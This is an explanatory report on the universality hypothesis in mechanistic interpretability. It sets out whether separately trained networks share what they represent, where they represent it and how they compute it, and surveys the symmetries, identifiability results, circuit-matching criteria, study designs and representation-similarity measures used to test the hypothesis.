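# Universality and model-specific organisation in neural network circuits: what is represented, where, and how it is computed

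## What universality means, and the three questions inside it

Universality is the claim that neural networks trained separately on similar tasks develop the same internal features or circuits. The claim belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines a trained network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training produces the features and circuits by adjusting the network's numbers, which start out random, until its outputs are good. Two networks that start from different random numbers end with different numbers, yet often perform almost equally well, which raises the question of whether they also work alike inside.

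### Inside a language model

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", a language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To compute these probabilities, the model gives each token a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and revises these vectors in a series of stages called layers.

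Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, if a prompt mentions the "Eiffel Tower" and ends in "of", a head might copy information about the tower to that final "of", where the model makes its prediction. An MLP block processes each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons all count as components.

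Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite what came before. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. For any one token,

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the total after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and m_ℓ is the output of its MLP block. Because the total is a plain sum, researchers can split it up again and ask what each component contributed, which is one reason why transformers suit this kind of analysis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field.

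### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for instance "this landmark is in France". A single neuron is often a poor guide to a feature because it can respond to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore usually look for a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. The sum rises when the property is present. This works for many features but not all. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

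A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, it might consist of a few early MLP blocks that retrieve facts about the tower and the later attention heads that move the city to the end of the sentence.

To find out whether a model represents a property, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activation vectors as input. If the probe can tell from the vectors for a thousand landmarks which ones are in France, the vectors contain that information, though the model may not use it. A researcher with no particular property in mind can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the vector, D is the dictionary, and z is a list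 of weights that are nearly all zero. The researcher then checks which texts activate each entry, and may find one that responds to Paris. Each model needs its own SAE, and entries with the same number in two models' dictionaries need not represent the same thing.

To show that a model uses a component, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation removes the component's activity, often by setting it to zero, and the researcher checks whether "Paris" is still the model's top prediction. Patching replaces the activity with activity from another input. In a common version, the researcher adds noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer predicts "Paris", then restores one component to the state it had on the clean sentence. The recovery in the probability of "Paris" measures how much that component contributes.

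### Where the hypothesis came from

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether neural networks that perform equally well learn largely the same features or "radically different sets of features that happen to perform similarly". They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, varying only the random starting values. The classifiers' final accuracies were within a fifth of a percentage point of one another. Li and colleagues used the term convergent learning for cases where networks learn largely the same features. Their definition included both one-to-one matches between features and cases where a group of features in one network represents the same information as a group in another.

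Li and colleagues correlated the activity of every neuron in one network with that of every neuron in the same layer of another. Many neurons had a counterpart with a correlation close to 1. For others, the best match reached only about 0.3, and they concluded that some features are rare and that training does not always produce them. They also found groups of neurons that spanned the same subspace in both networks, although the individual neurons divided it up differently. In their example, one network might use six neurons to represent human faces while another uses five.

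Li and colleagues compared neurons only between matching layers of the networks, so their test for shared features unintentionally tested for shared location too. A feature that had formed one layer earlier in the other network would have counted as missing.

Olah and colleagues gave the hypothesis its present name and extended it from features to circuits. The last of their three "speculative claims" about neural networks is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had examples for features. Four well-known image classifiers of different design all contained curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, and neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Some of these features also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled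 objects.

They said that proving universality for circuits would require finding the same features across several layers of several models, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. They had not done this, and they called their evidence "anecdotal". They also warned that a high correlation between two neurons does not make them the same feature, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will fire on many of the same photographs.

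### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks that are trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that the same underlying principles apply in all networks, but that each network implements them with its own, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

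Chughtai and colleagues distinguished weak from strong universality because they needed both terms to describe their results. They trained small networks on a family of exact mathematical tasks that includes clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum, and reverse-engineered the computation. The networks consistently followed one general method, but that method can use any of several interchangeable building blocks. Which blocks a network used, how many, and the order in which it learned them varied with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The researchers took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

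Bereska and Gavves later stated both versions as formal hypotheses. They define strong universality as the claim that the same core features and circuits arise "universally and consistently" in all models with similar tasks, data and training techniques. One well-documented exception is enough to refute this claim. Weak universality is very hard to refute, because any two networks that solve the same problem are likely to share some principle if it is described loosely enough. Almost any careful comparison is therefore likely to support weak but not strong universality, and that result on its own does little to help predict which particular findings will carry over.

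Authors also define the two terms differently. Barez and colleagues use weak universality to mean that models converge on the same algorithms, even where their internal representations differ, and strong universality to mean that the representations themselves converge. For Chughtai and colleagues, strong universality includes convergence on the exact circuit that implements the algorithm. The meaning of "weak universality is well supported" therefore depends on which definition the writer uses. The 2023 definition from Chughtai and colleagues fits claims about circuits better, so this report uses it from here on.

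### Three questions in one

Suppose that two models, A and B, both complete the sentence with "Paris". Their agreement leaves a good deal open.

The question of content is *what* networks A and B represent, meaning which properties of the input, regardless of where or how they do so. Both might have a feature for "in France" that a probe can recover. Or only A might have it, while B has simply stored "Eiffel Tower" together with "Paris".

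One can ask *where* a model represents or processes given content, that is, in which layers and components. Model A might retrieve the city in the MLP blocks of its first few layers, while model B might do so in attention heads or much deeper in the network.

The third question is how the model gets from the tower to the city. This is its mechanism, the steps by which it computes one content from another. Model A might look up the city at the word "Tower" and then copy it forward to the end of the sentence. Model B might copy the tower's name forward first and look up the city there. Ablating the MLP blocks at the word "Tower" would then ruin A's answer but affect B's much less. A network's model-specific organisation consists of the aspects of location and mechanism that differ from one trained network to another.

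Two models can match on some of these questions and differ on others, in most combinations but not all. They can represent the same thing but process it in different layers. They can hardly share a mechanism, though, unless both represent the things that its steps connect. Sharing a mechanism is therefore the most demanding kind of agreement, and representing the same things is not enough to establish it.

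Models do seem to differ in this way over facts like the one about the tower. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports patching and ablation experiments on 17 language models with 12 to 48 layers, using facts that the models could complete correctly. In most GPT and LLaMA models, recall depended mainly on early MLP blocks. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had a large effect, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store much of their factual knowledge in those layers.

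That conclusion may go too far. When Choe and colleagues removed the attention layer that had seemed most important in one small Qwen model, the measured effect fell by only 8%, while removing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. They attribute the gap to attention's ability to route information around a blocked layer, and a harsher form of ablation did reveal attention's role. One LLaMA model also relied on early attention, an exception within its family. It is safer to conclude that Qwen models use early attention as well as early MLP blocks. This difference concerns where the computation happens, and how each model gets from subject to answer remains poorly understood, according to the paper.

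### What depends on the answer

Olah and colleagues argued that the form interpretability research should take depends on whether universality holds. If it holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Chughtai and colleagues made a similar point about research on small networks, which people study because they are easy to analyse. Without universality, they argued, such work may still teach some general principles, but researchers should shift their effort to automated methods that can handle large models directly.

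Universality affects whether a tool built for one model can be reused in another. A probe that reads some property from layer 14 of one model may not work in a second model, where the activation vectors may have a different length, the property may lie along a different direction, and layer 14 may be the wrong layer to read. These differences could mean that every such tool has to be rebuilt from scratch for each model.

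The newest evidence is against that conclusion, at least for content. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models, using a linear map to translate one model's activations into another's. The map was used to transfer a refusal direction, which makes a model decline even harmless requests when added to its activations. With a map fitted only on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data, without labels, raised this to 102%. The content therefore transferred once translated, but the location still had to be checked. The experiments used a layer halfway through most models, but in the largest Qwen model the native refusal direction took effect only three quarters of the way through, which had to be established on that model itself.

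Editing depends more directly on location, because methods for correcting a fact change the weights thought to store it. Much of this work grew out of findings about MLP blocks in GPT models, but Choe and colleagues advise targeting attention more when editing Qwen models. Barez and colleagues caution that, even within a single model, identifying a mechanism and confirming it by intervention does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

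A safety audit can depend on all three answers. An auditor who reports that a model represents the harmfulness of a request is making a claim about content, and has some reason to expect the same of a similar model. If the auditor instead vouches for the model because they have traced how it decides to refuse, they are relying on a mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete mechanistic understanding of one model may not generalise to others. The audit would then have to be repeated for each new model.

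*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026) examined the three questions separately in two models of program code. It found that the models share what they represent, but not where they represent it or how they compute it. Because the study covers only two models, the wider evidence has to show how far this result holds.

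## Stating the claim: what counts as the same

Nobody could test the claim "induction heads are universal" as it stands. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The claim leaves open whether a similar head in a different layer would count, and which models it is about. Anyone who wants to test it has to make four choices before measuring anything:

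- the unit compared, which might be a neuron, a direction, a head, a circuit or a whole layer's activations
- the differences to ignore, such as the order of the neurons or the layer in which a head sits
- the set of models that the claim covers
- the result that would refute it

A testable version might be: "Every transformer language model with at least two layers, trained on at least ten billion tokens of text, has a head that, on repeated random sequences, puts more than half of its attention on the token after the current token's earlier occurrence." The unit is a head, which can be in any layer and have any number. One qualifying model without such a head would refute the claim. Testing a claim about nine models in ten would require sampling models and counting those with such a head.

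Papers often leave vague which models a claim covers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares this problem to the one cognitive scientists face when they study a sample of people to learn about people in general. Cognitive scientists at least know what population they are sampling from, even if they have relied too heavily on English speakers from rich Western countries. For language models, Trott argues, there are no clear principles for deciding what a representative sample would be. Extending a finding about a circuit in GPT-2 to other models takes a further argument.

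### Changes that leave the output alone

Some differences between networks have no effect on what they compute. If a researcher swaps two neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the block still computes the same function, because the next stage adds up the neurons' contributions and the order of a sum does not matter. A layer of 512 neurons can be ordered in 512! ways, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

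Training favours none of these orderings, because the starting weights of every neuron in the layer normally come from the same random distribution and the training rule treats all positions alike. If networks trained from two seeds each have exactly one detector of French landmarks in that layer, the chance that it has the same number in both is 1 in 512. "Neuron number 512 detects French landmarks" therefore cannot be universal, although "some neuron in this layer detects French landmarks" could be. Models fine-tuned from the same parent are an exception, since they inherit its numbering.

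A change to the weights that leaves the function intact is called a symmetry, and reordering neurons is one of several. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Tripling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three changes nothing downstream, so raw activation strengths are not comparable between networks. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists both this rescaling and a sign flip, which applies to activation functions that are symmetric about zero. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that the neurons in each MLP block of a transformer can be reordered independently of those in other blocks. Whole attention heads can also be reordered within a layer, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

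Inside an attention head there is more freedom still. The head decides where to attend by taking dot products between "query" vectors and "key" vectors, which form the rows of two matrices, Q and K. *GradMetaNet* (2025) gives the relevant symmetry: for any invertible matrix R, replacing Q with QR and K with KR^{−T} leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because

(QR)(KR^{−T})ᵀ = QRR^{−1}Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

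The individual numbers in a query vector therefore have no fixed meaning, though the attention pattern does.

The residual stream has a similar freedom in many current models. These models apply RMSNorm before each block reads the stream. RMSNorm rescales a vector according to its length, which rotation does not change. *ARO* (2026) shows that one can apply the same rotation to the stream in all layers, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and obtain exactly the same function. A claim about "coordinate 512 of the residual stream" is therefore no more reliable than one about neuron 512.

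Even the number of neurons devoted to a job can vary without affecting the rest of the network. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) use two such changes in *Not all solutions are created equal*. One duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, and the other adds a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. A mismatch like the one in Li and colleagues' example, between five face neurons and six, may therefore have no effect.

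A good comparison ignores these symmetries, but it is easy to also ignore transformations that change the network's function. Rotating the hidden layer of an MLP block generally changes the function, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The kind of map a comparison allows also affects the score. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) aligned the representations of two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M. The average error, as a fraction of the spread of the representations, was 0.219 when they allowed only reordering, 0.150 when they allowed rotation and 0.131 when they allowed any linear map. A looser alignment can hardly do worse, since it includes the stricter ones as special cases. A report that two models "match" therefore means little unless it states what kind of map the researchers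 allowed.

Matching activations do not imply matching weights either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Its evidence comes from models no larger than Pythia-70M. The rotation aligned activations across seeds, but a search through the known symmetries failed to align the weights at the same time. The paper suggests that this is because each MLP or attention component has several weight settings that give the same outputs for the same inputs.

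### Two ways to compute XOR

Two networks can also agree on every output while differing in ways that no symmetry removes. XOR takes two bits, a and b, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Both of the following networks compute it with two hidden neurons:

- Network A: h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂
- Network B: h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), output = h₁ + h₂

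| a, b | Count a + b | A's hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | A's output | B's hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Network A counts the ones and then corrects the case where there are two. Its first hidden neuron outputs the count. Network B checks whether the bits differ and in which direction. Its hidden layer sends (0,0) and (1,1) to the same point, so no probe could recover the count from it. A's hidden layer merges (0,1) and (1,0), so only B's distinguishes which bit was on. No map, linear or nonlinear, can therefore translate either hidden layer into the other for all four inputs.

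The networks also respond differently to interventions. Setting the second hidden neuron to zero makes A wrong on (1,1) and B wrong on (0,1). The networks even compute different functions outside the four inputs that define the task. At a = b = 0.5, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

Whether A and B differ in content or only in mechanism depends on which contents a researcher lists. Both networks represent the XOR of the bits, but they compute it through different intermediate results, which are also contents. If the list contains only XOR, the networks share content and differ in mechanism, but if it also includes the count, they differ in content too. A difference in mechanism is a difference in intermediate content, at a finer level of detail. A paper that reports shared content and different mechanisms should therefore say which contents it looked for, and readers should ask whether those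 included the intermediate results.

### When training fixes a representation

The XOR networks show that equal outputs do not always guarantee equal representations. Identifiability theory studies the conditions under which they do. Its name comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it exactly.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a central result for models that compute probabilities as

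p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the last activation vector before the output, and g(y) is the vector of output weights for a possible next token y. Suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. The ratio between the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" must then be the same in both models. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

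f(x)·(g(Paris) − g(Rome)) = f′(x)·(g′(Paris) − g′(Rome)).

Every pair of tokens gives another such equation. If the activation vectors have M entries, M pairs give Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between output vectors. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = Af′(x) with the same matrix A for every x, so the two representations are the same up to a linear map.

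The proof assumes that the output has this form, that the two models' probabilities are exactly equal, that their vectors have the same length, and that the possible answers are varied enough to make L and L′ invertible. This last assumption, the diversity condition, requires at least M + 1 possible answers. Language models easily meet that minimum because their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. The XOR networks fall short because their two hidden neurons would require at least three possible answers, and XOR has only two.

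The theorem covers only the last layer before the output. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem, but the models fall outside its assumptions because they differ in width and do not give identical probabilities.

Real models never produce exactly the same outputs, and producing nearly the same outputs is a much weaker condition. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between two models' outputs by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They built pairs of models that both place each input close to the output vector for its correct answer, but arrange the answers differently.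 Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean correlation between the representations after the best linear alignment, which would be 1 for a perfect match, never exceeded 0.001.

This can happen because the KL divergence weights each answer by its probability. Once both models give "cat" nearly all the probability, whether "dog" or "spaceship" comes second hardly affects the score. But those small probabilities contain the information about how the answers are arranged.

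Nielsen and colleagues also found a milder case in ordinary training. They trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional final representation on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, yet the correlation between the representations was only 0.55. The divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. Representing ten classes in two dimensions may also leave more of the arrangement to chance than in a normal network. The example shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, but it is weaker evidence about models whose predictions nearly coincide.

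A stricter measure of agreement does limit how much two models' representations can differ. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and answers, so that unlikely answers count as well. If two models are within ε on this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the length of the representation vectors. The result assumes models of the same family and vector length, invertible matrices like those above, and a comparison that covers all but one of the answers. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That means below 0.25 for two-dimensional representations, and below 0.0007 for the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries. The CIFAR-10 pair scored about 1.55. Few real pairs of models are likely to agree closely enough for the bound to be informative.

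Most work on circuits concerns earlier layers, for which theory has less to offer. Nelson and colleagues proved that two training runs will nearly agree at an earlier layer, up to rotation, reflection and shift, if training fixes the outputs and the rest of the network roughly preserves distances. If the rest of the network stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the remaining error is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is zero when L is zero. They acknowledge that this condition is difficult to test. Their paper, like *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), also distinguishes agreement between runs from agreement with the true factors behind the data, since two networks can share a representation that misrepresents those factors.

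Braun and colleagues analysed two-layer linear networks, which give the clearest view of what happens in a hidden layer with more dimensions than the task needs. The output is W₂W₁x and the hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q^{−1} leaves the output unchanged. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need, as long as the second layer cancels it. Braun and colleagues described every solution with the lowest possible training error and asked how much each kind restricts the similarities between inputs, measured as dot products of their hidden vectors. Without further restrictions, the similarities could be almost anything. They illustrated this with a perfect solution whose hidden vectors traced the outline of an elephant.

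The similarities become unique when a solution minimises either the combined size of the hidden activity and the second layer's weights, or the size of all the weights. In both cases the representation shows the task's structure and can vary only by rotation and reflection. Robustness to noise in the weights selects such solutions, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to weight noise, or training methods that favour small weights, may explain why separate networks so often end up with similar representations.

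Their theorems assume two linear layers, squared error, a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, and perfect optimisation. They assume nothing about the training data or the learning algorithm, so the results are general but do not predict which solution training will find. The team repeated the elephant demonstration with a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They drastically changed its hidden layer while keeping every predicted class on the training set the same. This required a special optimisation procedure, whereas ordinary training from small starting weights had produced a representation that reflected the digit classes.

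Much of the contrast between these results comes from whether the output constrains every dimension of the layer. In Roeder and colleagues' setting, the possible answers do this for the final layer. They don't for a wide hidden layer, so any agreement there has to come from the architecture, the data or the biases of the training procedure. Theory gives good reason to expect shared content near the output of models that behave almost identically, but whether the middle layers also share content is mostly an empirical question.

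### Ways in which two circuits can correspond

Similarity of representations is one thing to measure, but someone who claims that two models have the same *circuit* needs other criteria. Trott proposes five, inspired by the way neuroscientists compare cells between brains that are never wired identically:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job. Removing them should change behaviour in similar ways.
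- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, for example after two billion tokens.
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way, for example by reading the output of a particular kind of head in an earlier layer.
- Configurational: they correspond to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

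The functional criterion is the minimum requirement, and the others can hold or fail separately. Trott's test of heads that attend to the previous token found more consistency in timing than in position. Position cannot mean the head's number. A companion essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott, 2025), explains that head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is, but the order of layers is meaningful because each layer works on the results of earlier ones.

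These criteria do not correspond one to one with the division into content, location and mechanism. The positional criterion is about location, and the relational one is the closest to mechanism. It is easy to infer too much from the functional criterion, because two components can have the same effect on behaviour through different internal steps. Timing is a useful additional criterion, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since two different circuits could both form as soon as the data make them useful.

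Induction heads do well on these criteria. According to Trott, researchers have found them in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and points in training, and always working with a head that attends to the previous token. Trott knew of no work on the configurational criterion. Induction heads are an unusually favourable case, because tracking repeated tokens directly helps a model predict the next one. A circuit for a narrower task may be less consistent.

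### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

Comparing mechanisms usually requires first working out what each network does. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to avoid this step. They define an interpretation as a high-level description of how a model solves a task, and an implementation of it as any network that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

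The formal definition allows for degrees of equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent to within ε if every implementation of either one is less than ε away from some implementation of the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm that gives a score called congruity:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task. The variants should still solve it in the same way.
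2. Take two variants of model 1 and one of model 2. Check whether the first variant's representations are at least as close to those of its sibling as to those of model 2, allowing for linear maps. Score 1 if so and 0 if not.
3. Do the same starting from model 2, and add the two scores.
4. Repeat n times. If the total is s, congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, a variant should be as likely to lie closer to the other model as to its sibling, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If variants always lie closer to their siblings, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

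Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. They produced 100 small transformers of various shapes to implement each program. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups, so the score reflected broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

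They then studied published models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier circuit studies had concluded that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Congruity between the two families averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

That agrees with the earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence than the test with known programs. The score compares representations, so any conclusion about mechanism has to be inferred from it. GPT-2 and Pythia had different training data and somewhat different architectures, and either difference could make their representations differ even if both models followed the same steps. The supporting theorems also rest on assumptions that are hard to check in a large model, such as the assumption that small changes in a circuit cause only small changes in the representations.

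Sun and Toneva's definition works only after the researcher has fixed a level of detail, meaning a set of intermediate variables. They also prove that if the researcher may choose any variables, any two models with the same outputs have equivalent interpretations, because one can always describe both as a single step from input to output. In the XOR example, networks A and B are the same under that description and differ only if the researcher treats the count as a variable.

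### Choosing the models

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A study that changes one of these at a time can identify the source of a difference between models. Size is part of the architecture here, but it deserves separate treatment because so many claims are about scale.

| What differs | What can explain a difference between the models | What to watch for |
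|---|---|---|
| Seed | Chance in training | The seed often sets both the starting weights and the order of the data |
| Data | The data, if the difference exceeds that between seeds | Content and quantity should not change together |
| Size | Scale, with the same condition | Width, depth and the number of heads usually grow together |
| Architecture | The design, with the same condition | Size, tokeniser and training settings should stay the same |
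| Everything, as between models from different companies | Nothing in particular | The models may still share much of their training text |

Comparisons between networks that differ only in their random seed come first because they show how much networks vary by chance. Suppose the same kind of attention head appears in different layers of a model trained on French text and one trained on English text. If two English models with different seeds differ just as much, this is not evidence that language has an effect. With only one model per condition, researchers cannot distinguish an effect of the condition from chance variation.

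Finding the same feature in models from five companies is stronger support for universality than finding it in five seeds of one model, because the companies' models differ in more ways. Those differences also make it hard to explain why a feature is absent from some of the models. The comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia belongs in the last row of the table, so the low congruity between them cannot be attributed to any one cause.

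Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, different training data might matter only in large models. A factorial design, which trains networks for every combination of the factors, can detect such effects. Two datasets, two sizes and five seeds make 20 training runs, and adding a second architecture makes 40. That is practical for small networks but rarely for large ones. The Pythia models that Trott used already provide part of such a design, with nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same data.

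The number of seeds limits how strong a claim can be. If a circuit appears in nine seeds out of nine, the result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with the circuit being absent from up to 28% of runs. With 20 out of 20, the figure falls to 14%. Counting pairs of networks doesn't help, because the ten pairs formed by five networks still come from only five independent training runs.

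Researchers also need to decide in advance which runs to leave out. To test the effect of width, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 seeds at each of five widths and kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy. On a task with six classes, 16 of the 20 narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest passed. The remaining networks were more alike at greater widths. Leaving out failed runs is reasonable because a network that has not learned the task has no solution to compare, but the claim then covers only networks that succeed.

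## Comparing what is represented: similarity of whole representations

The broadest way to compare what two networks represent is to run both on the same inputs and compare all their activations at once, without deciding beforehand which features to look for. With n inputs, one layer of the first network gives a table X with n rows and d_x columns, and one layer of the second gives a table Y with n rows and d_y columns. Row i describes the same input in both. (A language model produces one vector per token, so researchers usually average these to get one row per text.)

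The tables' columns do not correspond, because neurons have no fixed order and directions have no fixed orientation. The tables may also differ in width. A similarity measure must therefore either map the columns of one table to those of another or compare how the rows within each table relate to one another.

### Three measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a map. It finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the n inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations are the singular values of

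Σ_XX^{−1/2} Σ_XY Σ_YY^{−1/2},

where Σ_XX and Σ_YY hold the covariances within each table and Σ_XY those between them. The usual score is their mean. Any invertible linear map of either table leaves it unchanged, so CCA ignores rotation and stretching. It also ignores how strongly the activations vary along a direction, and a faint direction counts as much as a dominant one. A variant called SVCCA discards the faint directions first.

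Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares rows. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes the dot product between every pair of inputs in each network, which gives two n × n tables. CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA ignores rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform rescaling, but stretching a single direction changes it. Directions with large variance dominate the score. There is also a version that replaces the dot product with an RBF kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), so that only pairs closer than roughly σ contribute much.

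Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) keeps less information still. For each input i, one lists the k inputs closest to it in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and takes the average share that the two lists have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Any change that leaves every list intact has no effect, however much it alters the distances.

mKNN, CCA and linear CKA can give very different scores for the same pair of networks. Suppose two networks each represent six landmarks by a single number. The first puts the two Paris landmarks at 0 and 1, the two in Rome at 10 and 11, and the two in London at 20 and 21. The second swaps the positions of Rome and London. In both networks, every landmark's nearest neighbour is the other one in its city, so mKNN with k = 1 gives a perfect score of 1. CCA gives 0.50 and linear CKA 0.25, because the cities are in a different order. Whether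 the networks represent landmarks similarly therefore depends on whether the claim is about how the landmarks are grouped or how the groups are laid out.

These scores use only activations, so they do not show how a network computed its representation. The two XOR networks of the previous section have identical outputs, so their linear CKA is 1 at the output, but it is 0.04 for their hidden layers. Comparing hidden layers can thus reveal different intermediate results. However, even a score of 1 at every layer would not establish that the two networks computed each layer in the same way, since different weights can turn the same inputs into the same activations.

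The scores also depend on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activations depend on both the trained model and its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain how well their representations align. Two models' representations may align closely on a mixture of text about cookery and tax law, but much less on text about tax law alone.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

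Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim based on such scores in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that networks trained on different data, for different objectives and even on different kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, the shadows are the training data, such as images and text, and the real things are the events in the world that produced them.

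Part of the evidence came from 78 vision models with different architectures and training. Huh and colleagues grouped the models by how well they did on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, then measured mKNN between the models in each group. The strong models resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

Huh and colleagues found more surprising evidence by comparing vision models with language models. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then checked whether each picture and its caption had the same nearest neighbours in the two models' representations. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it matched the vision models. Language models that matched more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. However, the highest alignment score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh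 and colleagues left open whether this reflected strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with much left to explain.

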